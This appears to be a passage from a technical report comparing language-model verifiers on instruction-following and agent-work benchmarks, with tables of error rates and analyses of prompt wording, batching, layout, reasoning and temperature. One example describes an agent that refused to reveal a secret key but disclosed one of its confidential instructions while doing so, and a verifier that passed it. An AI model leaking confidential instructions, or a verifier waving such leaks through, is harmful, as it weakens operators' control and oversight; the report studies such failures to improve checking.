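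| Judge on MCJudgeBench | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always *yes* | 0.850 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.569 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1 but was less accurate than a judge that always answers *yes*. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested both with and without it. It also lowered accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, presumably because the model answered *yes* less often and so caught more violations but also rejected more satisfied constraints.

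The judges did best on *yes*, less well on *no*, and by far the worst on *partial*. Most judges labelled partly met constraints *yes* more often than *partial*. A pass-or-fail verifier should fail a partly met constraint, so a *yes* would be a false acceptance. The benchmark has only 33 *partial* constraints, too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that people find the borderline cases difficult.

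IF-RewardBench has far more violations, and it reports F1 separately for satisfied and violated constraints. The human scores come from people who did not help make the labels.

| Judge on IF-RewardBench | F1, satisfied | F1, violated |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
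| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.014 below humans on satisfied constraints and 0.063 below them on violated ones. Scores on satisfied constraints differ little between models, because a model that marked every constraint as satisfied would score about 0.85. On violated constraints, Qwen-3-32B scored lower than a model that marked every constraint as violated, which would score about 0.41.

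Some of the difference between the two columns arises because F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. A verifier that misjudged 13% of satisfied constraints and 13% of violated ones would score 0.91 and 0.77 on this mix of constraints. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 and 0.68, so it probably misjudged violations at a higher rate. Taken at face value, its scores imply that it accepted about 40% of violations and rejected about 5% of satisfied constraints. The same calculation for humans gives 32% and 5%.

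These rates are rough and show the direction of the errors more reliably than their size. Wen and colleagues calculate F1 for each instruction and then average the results, which can lower the score for violations when an instruction has few of them.

### Which constraints and answers are hardest to check

The judges in IF-RewardBench were best at checking numbers and formats. They were worst, and furthest behind humans, at checking style and at checking *situation* constraints, which ask the model to play a role or respond within an imagined scenario. In *VerIF*, by contrast, the reasoning model QwQ-32B did worse on rules that a program could check than on questions of meaning. But *VerIF* asked which of two responses was better, while IF-RewardBench asks for a verdict on each constraint, so a judge can count the words or items for one rule at a time.

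Judges also had more trouble when an instruction combined its constraints into a sequence of tasks or a conditional rule. For example, an instruction may ask for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. The judge has to work out which language is required before it can check the answer.

Wen and colleagues tested how well each judge ranked several answers to the same instruction. The rankings were less accurate when there were more constraints and in conversations of four or more turns. Judges could also struggle with short instructions if the system prompt and the user's request conflicted. When they compared whole answers without a list of constraints, they tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user, although the system prompt should have taken priority. On one set of such conflicts, most judges ranked the answers less accurately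 than random guessing would have.

Judges also found it harder to rank answers from stronger models. Wen and colleagues suggest that these answers are better and more alike. Similar answers are harder to rank even if the verifier is just as accurate on each constraint, so this result doesn't prove that error rates rise with answer quality. But a stronger model probably leaves subtler violations and certainly leaves fewer. When violations are rarer, a larger share of the verifier's fail verdicts will be false alarms, even if neither error rate changes. A small model wrote the answers in MCJudgeBench, so checking them may be easier than checking a leading model's work.

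The results by category in RuVerBench show a similar pattern. On research reports, verifiers did best on format and usually worst on facts and logic. GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 95.1% on format but 86.4% on logic, a category that includes chains of reasoning, causes and unstated conditions. On coding records, the hardest categories were mostly tool use and compliance with project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% when checking whether an agent kept track of its plan, but 72.1% when checking its tool use. To check tool use, a verifier may have to inspect every command in the record, because a single bad one can break the constraint.

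### Verifying long reports and coding records

RuVerBench's overall score is the average balanced accuracy across the four categories in each domain. Peng and colleagues also scored the two groups of human annotators against the final labels.

| Verifier on RuVerBench | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
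| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

Human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records. The best model scored slightly higher than they did on reports and slightly lower on coding. The coding average combines internal annotators with hired ones, who understood programming and whom Peng and colleagues had selected in a trial. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal annotators but clearly worse than the hired ones.

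The comparison also favours the humans, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer became the final label. If both groups made the same mistake, it counts as correct, and a model that gave the right answer loses a mark.

Most models did much worse on coding records than on reports. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored almost 16 points lower. A good score on reports is therefore weak evidence that a model can check an agent's work. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the records' length and their mix of commands, failed attempts and repairs.

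Even at 89.4%, a verifier produces many false alarms when most constraints are met. The coding part has 698 satisfied constraints and 145 violated ones. If GPT-5.4 misjudged 10.6% of each, it would catch about 130 violations and wrongly fail about 74 satisfied constraints, so more than a third of its fail verdicts would be wrong. In a loop that rewrites failed work, the agent would spend much of its effort changing things already correct.

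### When the verifier has to open files

In BankerVerifierBench, much of the evidence is inside the files that the agent produced. A constraint may require the verifier to recalculate a figure, trace a formula from one sheet to another, or look at the layout of a slide. Dücker and colleagues compared four systems, each of which gives a language model access to the evidence in a different way:

- *Gandalf*, their own system, lets the model choose which files to open and run its own checks.
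- *Archipelago* extracts the contents of changed files and passes them to the model as text.
- *Agent-as-a-Judge* inspects files through a planned series of steps.
- *AutoRubric* gives the model the record of the agent's actions, but no access to the files.

Dücker and colleagues report enough error counts to calculate both error rates for several combinations of system and model. Violations are the positive class in the F1 scores.

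| System | Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.864 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4 | 4% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.892 |
| Gandalf | GPT-6.1-Sol | 3% | 16% | 0.81 | 0.849 |
| Archipelago | Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.852 |
| Archipelago | GPT-5.4 | 9% | 24% | 0.67 | 0.765 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.702 |

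With the same model, Agent-as-a-Judge accepted more than twice as many violations as Gandalf. Both can inspect the files, so access alone doesn't make a verifier reliable. AutoRubric, which can't open the files, was wrong on only 11.1% of constraints with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 9.2% for Gandalf. The record of an agent's actions often contains the evidence needed to check a constraint, because it includes the command that wrote each number or created each section.

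AutoRubric's error rate was 5.9% for checking whether a number matched its source and 17.0% for checking visual presentation. Gandalf's error rate for presentation was nearly as high, at 16.1%. Tracing a value between parts of the work was hard for all four systems, with error rates from 14% to 29%.

A second, private set of 396 constraints covers personal tasks such as sending messages and booking appointments, where success depends on a change in an application and may leave little trace in a document. With Gemini 3 Flash, Archipelago rejected half of the satisfied constraints, compared with about 10% on the banking tasks, and accepted fewer than 3% of the violations. It probably rejected so many satisfied constraints because it had no evidence that the agent had sent a message or made a booking. Gandalf could query the applications and rejected only 4% of the satisfied constraints.

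Dücker and colleagues designed both the benchmark and its strongest system, Gandalf, so Gandalf's lead over older systems should be read with some caution. But they also tested RewardKit, a separate tool that works similarly, and with GPT-5.4 it reached an F1 of 0.880, close to Gandalf's 0.892. This suggests that letting the model inspect the agent's work directly matters more than the details of Gandalf.

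### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues examined the mistakes of leading models on RuVerBench and found that the models tended to accept partial evidence or add requirements. Both are errors under the instructions they gave human annotators. A constraint with several mandatory parts is met only if every part is met, and an agent's stated intention to do something doesn't prove that it did it. Annotators also had to accept different wording with the same meaning and could not add conditions of their own.

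Models usually accept an answer wrongly when it gives only partial evidence of meeting a constraint. One constraint required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row because it gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, even though the required items were missing. Another constraint required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. The report included a statement of that time frame, so Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it and missed older evidence in the text.

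The same thing happens in coding records. One rule told an agent to combine similar tests into one test with different inputs. GPT-5.4 marked the rule as followed after finding that the agent had done this for some tests, although other repetitive tests remained. When a constraint applies to every case, the verifier has to look for a counterexample rather than stop at a few good cases. MCJudgeBench's judges made a similar mistake when they labelled partly met constraints *yes*.

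Models can wrongly reject an answer by inventing requirements. In one case, an answer described filters on the coding site GitHub that detect matches with public code. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the answer because it didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard. The annotators had accepted the description as equivalent.

A verifier can also be too lenient because it checks a different constraint from the one it was given. One rule required an agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a record in which the agent wrote in English, because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is normally sensible, but here it broke the rule. In a simplified example based on a real record, an agent had to keep its instructions secret. It correctly refused to reveal a password-like key, but cited one of the secret instructions as the reason. The verifier passed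 the agent for protecting the key, even though it had revealed an instruction.

### Strict and lenient verifiers

Models with similar overall scores can make opposite kinds of error, and a model's strictness depends on what it is checking. On RuVerBench's coding records, Peng and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as strict because it often treated optional conditions as required or applied rules to situations that hadn't arisen. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were both lenient, often accepting partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

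These descriptions come from reading errors by hand, but BankerVerifierBench measures error rates. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 in Gandalf cut the false acceptance rate from 14% to 4% and raised the false rejection rate from 7% to 10%. The same replacement also made Archipelago stricter, but its false rejection rate rose much more, from 10% to 24%. This may be because a strict model marks a constraint as violated when the extracted text lacks proof that it was met, while Gandalf lets the model open the file and find that proof.

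A single score can hide these differences. In Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol have F1 scores of 0.864 and 0.849, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But each time they checked the whole set, Gemini accepted about 115 violations and GPT-6.1-Sol accepted about 22. A bank that wants to stop faulty work from reaching clients would prefer GPT-6.1-Sol. If its staff had to investigate every fail, they might prefer Gemini, which wrongly failed about 111 constraints, compared with 266 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

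The newer model isn't always the better verifier, either. GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 and a higher J than GPT-6.1-Sol in the same system.

### Are violations easier to detect in SEQUOR because they are deliberate?

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions in 50-turn conversations, found that verifiers were far better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. Before using a language model to grade those conversations, the researchers tested four candidates on single answers. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each write two answers to every pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to break it. They labelled each answer according to the instruction its writer had received and checked only a sample by hand.

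| Judge in SEQUOR | Correct on answers meant to comply | Correct on answers meant to violate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% |

All four judges accepted fewer than 2% of the violations but wrongly rejected about 9% to 15% of the valid answers. They probably missed so few violations because deliberate violations are obvious. A model told to break a 100-word limit can write 400 words, whereas one that tries to keep to the limit and fails may write 104. By design, the judges also never had to assess an answer that met most of a requirement. Similarly, on Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected every random plan but accepted 38% of the invalid plans it had written itself. Using equal numbers of valid and invalid answers doesn't explain the judges' results, because the mix doesn't change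 either error rate.

A comparison with IF-RewardBench supports this explanation. If GLM-4.7 kept its SEQUOR error rates on IF-RewardBench's mix of constraints, its F1 on violations would be about 0.88. Its predecessor, GLM-4.6, scored 0.531 there, and humans scored 0.744. One version upgrade is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since it would put the model far ahead of people. The violations in SEQUOR must be easier to find, or its labels clearer, or both.

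The same model, GPT-oss-120B, had a balanced accuracy of about 94% in SEQUOR, 89% on RuVerBench's research reports and 77% on its coding records. The longer material probably explains part of that decline, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberate violations.

The way Canaverde and colleagues chose their constraints also made violations easier to find. They kept a constraint only if three judges agreed on whether answers met it in at least 70% of cases, which removed many of the subjective constraints that cause trouble in IF-RewardBench. To remove constraints that models tended to meet without being asked, they also required each constraint to receive a fail from every judge on at least 70% of ordinary answers. This second filter favoured constraints that the judges were already inclined to mark as failed, and three of the four models tested later had been among these judges.

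Some of the apparent false rejections may be labelling errors. A model can easily break a rule on purpose, but it may fail when it tries to follow one. If GPT-5.2 tried to write an answer without pronouns and left one in, the answer would still be labelled compliant, and a judge that spotted the pronoun would be marked wrong. The researchers checked only a sample, so the actual false rejection rates could be lower than those in the table.

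A verifier can be better at catching violations than at confirming compliance even when the violations aren't deliberate. The failures in BankerVerifierBench arose naturally and were labelled by experts, yet Gandalf with GPT-5.4 accepted only 4% of violations while rejecting 10% of satisfied constraints. The judges in SEQUOR may also be strict. To tell whether strict judges or deliberate violations explain SEQUOR's results, researchers would need to give the same judges deliberate and accidental violations of the same constraints, with human labels for both. None of these benchmarks does that, so SEQUOR's false acceptance rates of under 2% are best read as rates for obvious violations.

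## How do the wording, grouping and format of the checks change the verdicts?

Besides choosing a model and temperature, the operator of a verifier decides how strict the instructions are, how many constraints go into each call, how to lay out the prompt, whether the model reasons first, and what form the verdict takes. Some of these choices can change balanced accuracy by more than 20 points on long coding records. In tests on short answers, the effects are usually no more than three or four points.

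### Strict and flexible wording

Peng and colleagues added one of two instructions to their normal RuVerBench prompt. The strict instruction was to pass a constraint only if the candidate met it explicitly and completely, and to fail it if the evidence was implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible instruction was to accept different wording with the same meaning. Six models then checked a fixed fifth of the benchmark. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy each model gained or lost, and orders the models by their score on coding records with the normal prompt.

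| Model | Coding, strict | Coding, flexible | Reports, strict | Reports, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

On coding records, strict wording lowered the scores of the three stronger models and raised those of the three weaker ones. The size of the change was less clearly related to model strength. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6 was the best of the six on coding records and had the second-largest change.

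A strict instruction raises the amount of evidence needed for a pass, so the verifier fails more candidates that break a constraint but also more that meet it. In the travel company's example, the stricter verifier's false acceptance rate was 30 points lower and its false rejection rate 10 points higher, so balanced accuracy rose by half the difference, or 10 points. Suppose the company tightened the prompt again, and the verifier caught one more of the 20 violations but wrongly failed 16 more of the 80 satisfied constraints. The false acceptance rate would fall by 5 points and the false rejection rate would rise by 20, so balanced accuracy would drop by 7.5 points.

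By the same arithmetic, the strict prompt lowered the sum of Qwen3.5-27B's two error rates by 23.6 points and raised Kimi K2.6's by 18.4. Peng and colleagues report only balanced accuracy, so we have to infer how each error rate changed. Qwen3.5-27B had probably been accepting many violations, and caught more of them under the strict prompt. Kimi K2.6 had probably been catching most violations already, so it mainly began to fail checks it had correctly passed before.

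The strict prompt also sets a slightly different standard from the one behind the labels. Human annotators had to accept clear paraphrases, so a verifier that marks a constraint as failed because the evidence is only implicit may be following its instructions and still be scored as wrong. The problem is worse for coding records, because many of their rules apply only in certain situations. If the situation never arises, the record contains no explicit evidence that the agent followed the rule.

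The coding figures are based on probably only about 29 violations, among the 169 constraints that make up a fifth of the coding part. The overall score averages four categories. The smallest, planning, has 18 constraints in the subset and perhaps three violations, so changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by about 4 points. Repeated runs of the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 1 point or less, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger effects, but another set of records could give quite different figures.

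### What to do when in doubt

A prompt can also tell the verifier what to do when it finds no clear evidence either way. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on plans for using software tools. In each of its 3,808 tasks, a model is given a user's request and a list of 8 to 19 tools, and must write the sequence of tool calls that would fulfil the request. A program compares the plan with a reference answer of two to five calls and scores the choice of tools, the names of the inputs, the order of the calls, and how much of the request the plan covers. Six judges score the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1, with or without seeing the reference. *Alignment* is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the program's.

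The standard prompt told the judges to give 1 unless they found a clear violation. A judge that always gave 1 would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score, which was 84.5% for Llama-3.3-70B's plans on the hardest requests. Without the reference, the six judges had alignments between 83.3% and 84.6%, so they matched the program about as well as a judge that always gave 1.

When Verma and colleagues changed the default score from 1 to 0.5, average alignment on hard requests rose by 1 point or less for plans from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. It rose by 4.1 points for plans from Llama-3.1-8B and by 5.6 points for plans from SmolLM3-3B, a very small model. They attribute the larger gains to weaker plans, where a default score of 1 hides more errors, but this can't fully explain the difference because GPT-5.4's plans scored slightly lower against the reference than Llama-3.1-8B's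 did.

Verma and colleagues also compared their detailed prompt, which defines each score, with a brief one that asks how well the agent performed on the four points. The judges could see the reference with both prompts. With Qwen3-32B judging Llama-3.3-70B's plans, the detailed prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With QwQ-32B judging SmolLM3-3B's plans, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

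Part of that advantage probably comes from telling the judge how the program works. The program checks the names of inputs but ignores their values, and the detailed prompt told judges to do the same. A judge with the brief prompt could lose alignment by correctly objecting to a wrong value.

### One constraint per call or several

Checking each constraint in a separate call uses many tokens when the candidate is long, because the model has to reread the candidate each time. The average coding record in RuVerBench has about 49,000 tokens, so five separate checks use about 245,000 input tokens. Putting all five constraints in one prompt cuts that by roughly four-fifths.

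On coding records, checking several constraints per call greatly reduced balanced accuracy. The table shows the change from one constraint per call for four of the six models that Peng and colleagues tested.

| Constraints per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| Three | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| Four | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
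| Five | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

On the coding part, all six models lost accuracy with four or five constraints per call. Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points, which would leave it at about 53%, barely better than guessing, if it started from its score of about 84% on the whole coding part. On research reports, the changes ranged from −6.5 to +2.3 points, and with four constraints per call no model's accuracy changed by more than 2 points.

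Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how evidence in coding records is spread across commands, edits, failures and repairs. A verifier with five constraints must search the same long record for five different things. Formatting errors may have contributed too. When they couldn't extract a verdict from an output, Peng and colleagues assigned a random one, which pulls balanced accuracy towards 50%. One malformed answer to a grouped prompt could randomise several verdicts. They don't say how often this happened, so the losses may overstate how much worse the models' judgement became.

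*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026), a system that writes constraints for grading open-ended answers, checks one constraint per call. The verifier is given the answer and the constraint but not the original request, so each constraint has to make sense by itself. Under its guide, each constraint must have an explicit pass condition, contain a single requirement, and not refer to other constraints. For the couple's trip, "visits fall within opening hours" might become "the castle visit ends by 17:00", and a constraint that covered both the budget and the politeness of the message would be split in two.

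Splitting a compound constraint into separate checks should make it harder for a verifier to pass the whole constraint on partial evidence, but each added check also gives the verifier another chance to reject a correct plan.

### Order and layout

The order and format of the prompt shouldn't affect a judge's verdicts. To test this, Lee and colleagues ran each MCJudgeBench judge at temperature 0 with its normal prompt and three variants, then counted how many verdicts differed from those with the normal prompt. One variant reordered the constraints, another replaced the numbered list with labelled fields, and the third put the constraints before the instruction and the answer.

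They also kept the prompt fixed and changed the answers. A language model paraphrased the answers or rearranged their parts, and human annotators kept the 201 of 282 versions that left every label unchanged. For example, "Sunlight glows on a still pond" became "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond".

| Judge | Changed by prompt layout | Counting unreadable outputs as changes | Changed by rewording the answer |
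|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 5.7% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 8.6% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.5% | 27.6% | 4.5% |

The middle column adds outputs from which a program couldn't read the verdicts, such as answers in the wrong format. Lee and colleagues don't report these outputs separately, but the gap between the first two columns implies that Llama 3.2 3B lost between 17% and 19% of its verdicts this way. The commercial models lost less than 1%. Anyone using a small model therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts, because treating them as passes would let unchecked work through.

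Most of the changes in verdict were noise rather than a consistent decline in accuracy. When a new layout changed whether a verdict was correct, it was usually about as likely to fix an error as to introduce one. The largest net effect was on GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Layout changed whether its verdict was correct in 7.1% of cases, and 64% of those changes introduced errors, so its accuracy fell by about 2 points.

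These percentages may slightly overstate the effect of layout, because the test has no control in which the same prompt runs twice at temperature 0. But for several commercial models, a new layout changed more verdicts than a rerun at temperature 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, the rerun changed the verdict on 2.5% of constraints, and the new layout changed it on 6.2%.

Rewording matters when a model revises its work. If the travel planner rewrites a plan to fix the castle visit, it may also reword other parts, and the verifier may then reverse its verdict on a constraint that the plan met all along. Several commercial judges were least stable under changes of layout or wording when they had to check an answer against its source material.

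### Reasoning before the verdict

In MCJudgeBench, reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, and improved accuracy for all but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with | Macro-F1 without | Macro-F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.822 | 0.848 | 0.585 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.637 |
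| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.518 | 0.569 |

GPT-5.2 had the largest gain in accuracy, equal to about 22 of the 653 constraints. In AgentJudgeBench, reasoning made almost no difference. Verma and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with reasoning on and off in 24 combinations of plan writer, difficulty and access to the reference, and its alignment never changed by more than 0.3 points.

The two tasks require different amounts of interpretation. In MCJudgeBench, the judge decides whether a piece of prose meets a requirement fully, partly or not at all. In AgentJudgeBench, a judge with the reference mostly compares the names and order of a few tool calls, which takes little interpretation. A judge without the reference is instructed to give full marks unless it finds a clear violation, so reasoning that only raises a doubt won't change its score.

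AgentJudgeBench's result also comes from only one judge, QwQ-32B, which is built to reason before it answers. If it still did so with the reasoning setting switched off, the comparison would show no effect. When a verdict depends on a calculation, the benefit of reasoning first can be much larger than in either benchmark, as it was for GPT-4 on Game of 24.

The order of the reason and the verdict also matters for a model with no separate reasoning stage, because a written reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. RuVerBench's prompt for coding records requires the reason before the verdict, while its prompt for research reports requires a "yes" or "no" before the justification. Seventeen of its 18 models reason before they write anything, so the order probably mattered little for them. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, was also the only model to score higher on coding records than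 on reports. The order may have contributed, although Peng and colleagues didn't test this.

### Pass, partial or a score

A middle label such as *partial* separates borderline cases from clear ones, but the operator still has to decide whether to accept them. Models also differ in how often they use it. In AgentJudgeBench, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were half marks, compared with 28% of GPT-5.4's. Verma and colleagues found that about 95% or more of the disagreements involved a half mark, both for the pair of judges that agreed most and for the pair that agreed least.

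Verma and colleagues also converted the judges' three-level scores to two levels, which raised alignment by 7 to 13 points. They changed each half mark to 1 if the program's score was at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. This used the correct answer to resolve every half mark in the judge's favour, so the increase is not evidence that pass-or-fail verdicts are more accurate. An operator does not have the correct answer and must choose in advance whether half marks pass.

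If the verifier gives a numerical score, the operator makes the equivalent choice by setting a cut-off. Parmar and colleagues give the example of 95 for PlanGEN, on a scale from −100 to 100, so a plan that scores 94 would go back for revision. Lowering the cut-off to 80 would let through more valid plans and more invalid ones, much as a more lenient prompt would. But with a score, the operator can try different cut-offs on labelled plans without running the verifier again.

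Among about 1,100 answers to financial and scientific questions, those with higher PlanGEN scores were more likely to be right. This supports using the score to pick the best of several plans, as one version of PlanGEN does, but it doesn't show that 95 is a good cut-off. If a new version of the model gave 93 to plans that used to get 97, the system would reject them, even if it still ranked every plan in the same order.

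Changing the scale can cause a similar problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models rate the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They converted the ratings to a common range and measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher, even when the rankings match. Each model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxic text but 0.74 for answers to open-ended questions. A cut-off of 4.75 out of 5 may therefore accept different answers from a cut-off of 95 out of 100. The models ran at temperature 1, so random variation may explain some of the difference.

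Li and colleagues also compared the models' average scores with those of 12 graduate students on 150 items. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to show which is better, and the best scale varied between the six sets of 25 items. The study didn't include a pass-or-fail scale, and the raters gave each item a single score instead of checking it against a list of constraints, so it can't show whether a score with a cut-off works better than a pass-or-fail verdict on each constraint.

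A score can also be calculated from pass-or-fail verdicts. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical constraints a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1, and divide the weights of the constraints passed by the total. Suppose the travel company treats the budget and opening hours as critical, the journey times and vegan meals as major, and the polite message as minor. The couple's trip fails only on opening hours, so it scores 12 out of 17, or 0.71. The separate verdicts also show which constraint failed, unlike a single score from the model. But if the company approves any trip that scores at least 0.7, it would approve this one, even though the castle visit runs half an hour past closing time.

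## What does temperature do to a verdict, and why is zero not fully repeatable?

Even with a fixed model, prompt and format, a verifier can return different verdicts on the same plan, because it normally draws each token at random. A lower temperature makes the verdicts more repeatable by raising the probability of whichever verdict already has the higher score, even if that verdict is wrong.

### How temperature changes a single verdict

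Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum covers every token. Suppose the verifier answers with one token, and only "pass" and "fail" have a realistic chance. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*z*ₚₐₛₛ / *T*) leaves only the gap between the two scores, *d* = *z*(pass) − *z*(fail):

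*P*(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d* / *T*))

Two runs disagree if one passes the constraint and the other fails it. This can happen in either order, so if *p* is the probability of a pass, the probability of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). With a gap of 1, the results are:

| Temperature | Probability of a pass | Probability that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
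| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so the software picks the highest-scoring token instead (*greedy decoding*).

Temperature affects the verdict most when the logits for pass and fail are close. With a gap of 5 instead of 1, the verifier passes the constraint 99.3% of the time even at temperature 1, and two runs disagree only 1.3% of the time.

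The flip rate also depends on the number of runs. With a gap of 1 at temperature 1, two runs disagree 39% of the time, but five runs include at least one disagreement 79% of the time. Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count flips in the same way.

Now suppose "pass" scores 1 higher than "fail" for the castle visit, which overruns closing time and should fail. The verifier wrongly passes it 73% of the time at temperature 1, 97% at 0.3, and every time at 0, so lowering the temperature makes the error more likely. If "fail" scored 1 higher instead, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 would cut the false acceptance rate from 27% to 3%.

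Across many constraints, the effect of temperature depends on how often the top-scored verdict is correct. Suppose a verifier checks ten broken constraints, and the scores of the two verdicts differ by 1 on each. If "fail" has the higher score for seven of them, the verifier accepts an average of 4.1 at temperature 1 and exactly 3 at temperature 0. If "fail" has the higher score for only four, it accepts an average of 5.5 at temperature 1 and exactly 6 at temperature 0. Experiments at several temperatures are needed to find out which case is more typical, because the formula alone can't show this.

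### When the verifier reasons first

If the verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict, temperature affects every token of that reasoning. The probability of a pass is then an average over all the texts the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is:

*P*(pass) = Σᵣ *P*(*r*) × *P*(pass | *r*)

where *r* is one possible piece of reasoning. Greedy decoding follows a single path through these possibilities, and that path may not end in the most probable verdict.

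For example, suppose the verifier could begin its check of the castle visit in three ways:

- With probability 0.4, it compares only the arrival time with the closing time. Since 16:30 is before 17:00, it passes the visit.
- With probability 0.3, it adds an hour to the arrival time, gets 17:30, and fails the visit.
- With probability 0.3, it works back from closing time to a latest arrival of 16:00, and fails the visit.

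At temperature 1, the verifier correctly fails the visit in 60% of runs. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely opening and wrongly passes the visit every time. If the opening depends on a single draw, the share of wrong passes rises from 40% at temperature 1 to 47% at 0.5 and 57% at 0.3. This difference between the verdict at temperature 0 and the most common verdict at temperature 1 is a standard argument for majority voting. In other cases, the most likely opening leads to the right verdict, and a lower temperature helps.

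When a model reasons before giving a verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict. If the model has just written that the visit ends half an hour after closing, "fail" will have a much higher score than "pass". Most of the randomness therefore comes from the reasoning, where two runs can diverge at any of hundreds of tokens. This may be why Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its labels much more often in MCJudgeBench when it reasoned first.

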